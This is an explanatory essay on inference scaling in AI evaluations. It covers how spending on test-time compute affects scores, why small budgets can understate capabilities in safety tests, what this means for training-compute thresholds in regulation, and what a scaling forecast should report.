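Total spending can rise because an agent thinks longer about the same task or because it takes on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two by comparing an agent's cost with what a person would charge. If an agent spends $2 on a task that a person would do for $100, and $20 on one that a person would do for $1,000, it spends 2% of the human cost both times. If it instead spends $20 on the $100 task because it often fails with $2, the share rises to 20%. Redwood Research calls only the second case "inference scaling". That kind of increase can't continue indefinitely, because hiring a person eventually becomes cheaper.

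Redwood Research suspected that most progress during 2025 came from agents completing larger tasks for a similar fraction of what a human would cost. Its illustrative charts use invented data, so they are not evidence for this. AISI has since measured part of this relationship. Across hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose in proportion to the time a person would need, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A task ten times as long therefore took roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

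A smooth scaling curve can reflect only the mix of task sizes in a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, and an agent solves each one as soon as its budget allows. The agent's score rises by 20 points with every doubling of the budget, from 20% at 1 million tokens to 100% at 16 million. This slope doesn't show that thinking longer helps with a task the agent has already had enough tokens to finish, and it would change on a benchmark with a different mix of sizes, even in the same subject. An evaluator can separate the effect of task size from the benefit of extra thinking by drawing one curve for short tasks and another for long ones.

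### Choosing what to forecast

If scores depend on spending, evaluators also have to decide what counts as ability. A July 2026 note from METR compares several measures. The usual one is the score at a fixed amount of spending, which works well if the curve levels off early. If it doesn't, evaluators can report the score at which it nearly levels off, the cost of reaching a chosen score, or the gain from additional spending. Another option is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. Agents tend to do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones.

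The note describes two common patterns of returns, log-linear and power law. In a power law, each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose an agent scores 10% with $1 and 20% with $10. Both patterns fit these two scores perfectly, but the log-linear pattern predicts 30% with $100 and 40% with $1,000, while the power law predicts 40% and 80%.

METR also warns that one long run may not give the same curve as separate runs at different budgets. Evaluators can let an agent work to 50 million tokens and note what it had achieved at each point, which produces the whole curve from a single run. But an agent may begin by exploring if it expects to have a week and go straight for an answer if it expects to have an hour. The early part of a long run can then understate what the agent would do with a small budget, which would make the curve look too steep.

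The horizontal axis of a scaling curve should include every cost, such as the price of running experiments. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, records the cost of using the model and treats most tool calls as free. It allows only three calls per question to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, so if an agent needs a fourth, its score may level off however many tokens it has left.

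### Consequences for safety tests

A test with a small compute budget can miss a dangerous ability. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might succeed on 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a threshold in a risk assessment. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Tillman expects the problem to get worse if models can extrapolate well beyond the compute they used in training.

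Extrapolating a scaling curve is a weak substitute for testing at the larger token budget. Suppose evaluators make 100 independent attempts at each of 2, 4 and 8 million tokens and measure success rates of 5%, 10% and 16%. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of tokens predicts 30% at 50 million. Even if the true curve is exactly straight, sampling error alone gives this forecast a margin of about 17 points either way, so the true rate could be 13% or 47%. Making four times as many attempts would halve the margin but would not show whether the curve stays straight beyond 8 million tokens.

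The forecast is still useful for deciding where to spend money. A steep curve is a good reason to pay for a full test at 50 million tokens. But the forecast is a much weaker basis for declaring a model safe, because an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Scaling curves from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check, can lead to forecasts that are too high in other fields. A developer who applied the slope from mathematics to medical advice or legal research could promise users improvements that don't happen. A forecast can also be too low if the model's tools change, as it would have been for GPT-5 mini on obscure facts once the model could search. A safety forecast should therefore be based on the kind of task that causes concern, with the tools and feedback that a real user would have.

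### Consequences for rules based on training compute

Some proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that these thresholds may become less useful as performance depends more on test-time compute. A model below the threshold might match one above it by using more compute at test time.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much extra test-time compute is needed to make up for less training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Using a tenth of the training compute therefore required about 14 times as many tokens at test time. The paper puts this tradeoff at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these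 figures give about 1.2.

If the rate held, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that extra tokens could close such a large gap, because scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period studied. But the curves join the averages of different top-scoring models, so they don't show how a single model scales. They also can't show what an unusually good model of a given size could do.

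The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On the programming benchmark SciCode, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. A regulator therefore could not use one conversion factor to adjust a training compute threshold for every kind of ability.

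Developers can also plan for heavy use at test time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula for the error of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and sampled k times:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the error that remains however large the other quantities become. The researchers estimated all the constants from 106 small models. When the compute for training and the compute for sampling are each fixed, the formula predicts better results from a much smaller model trained on much more data, because each sample then takes less compute. The researchers trained such models and confirmed the advantage. Two models can therefore have the same training compute, and the same status under a threshold, but gain different amounts from repeated attempts. All of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and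 the extra compute was used for more samples, not longer chains of reasoning, so the result may not hold for large reasoning models.

### What a forecast should report

A useful check is to predict the score at the highest tested budget from the scores at lower ones, but this is not enough on its own. For the trained Qwen model, a line through the scores at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens predicts 44% at 8,000, well within the margin of error of the actual 50.4%. The same approach fails at 16,000 tokens because the model has passed its training cap. A forecast should state the training cap if it is known and otherwise allow for the curve to flatten at any point beyond the tested range.

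A forecast from a scaling curve should name the problem family used to fit the curve, the family it is meant to predict, and any evidence that their slopes are similar. It should give the range of budgets, the share of answers that finished at each one, the scoring rule, and the tools and feedback available. It should also state which curve was fitted and what other plausible curves would predict. Singh and Singh recommend presenting direct measurements, the range of values that fit the data, and forecasts that depend on a model as separate kinds of result.

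On AIME problems, the trained Qwen model scored 1.1%, 22.7% and 50.4% with budgets of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Its training cap was 8,000 tokens, so a forecast for 16,000 would have had to rely on scores at or below the cap. The forecast might have been about 50% if the curve flattened at the cap, 74% if it followed a straight line, or 93% if it followed a logistic curve. Sampling error would have widened this range at both ends. The actual score of 56.5% falls within the range, but the range is too wide to replace a test at 16,000 tokens.
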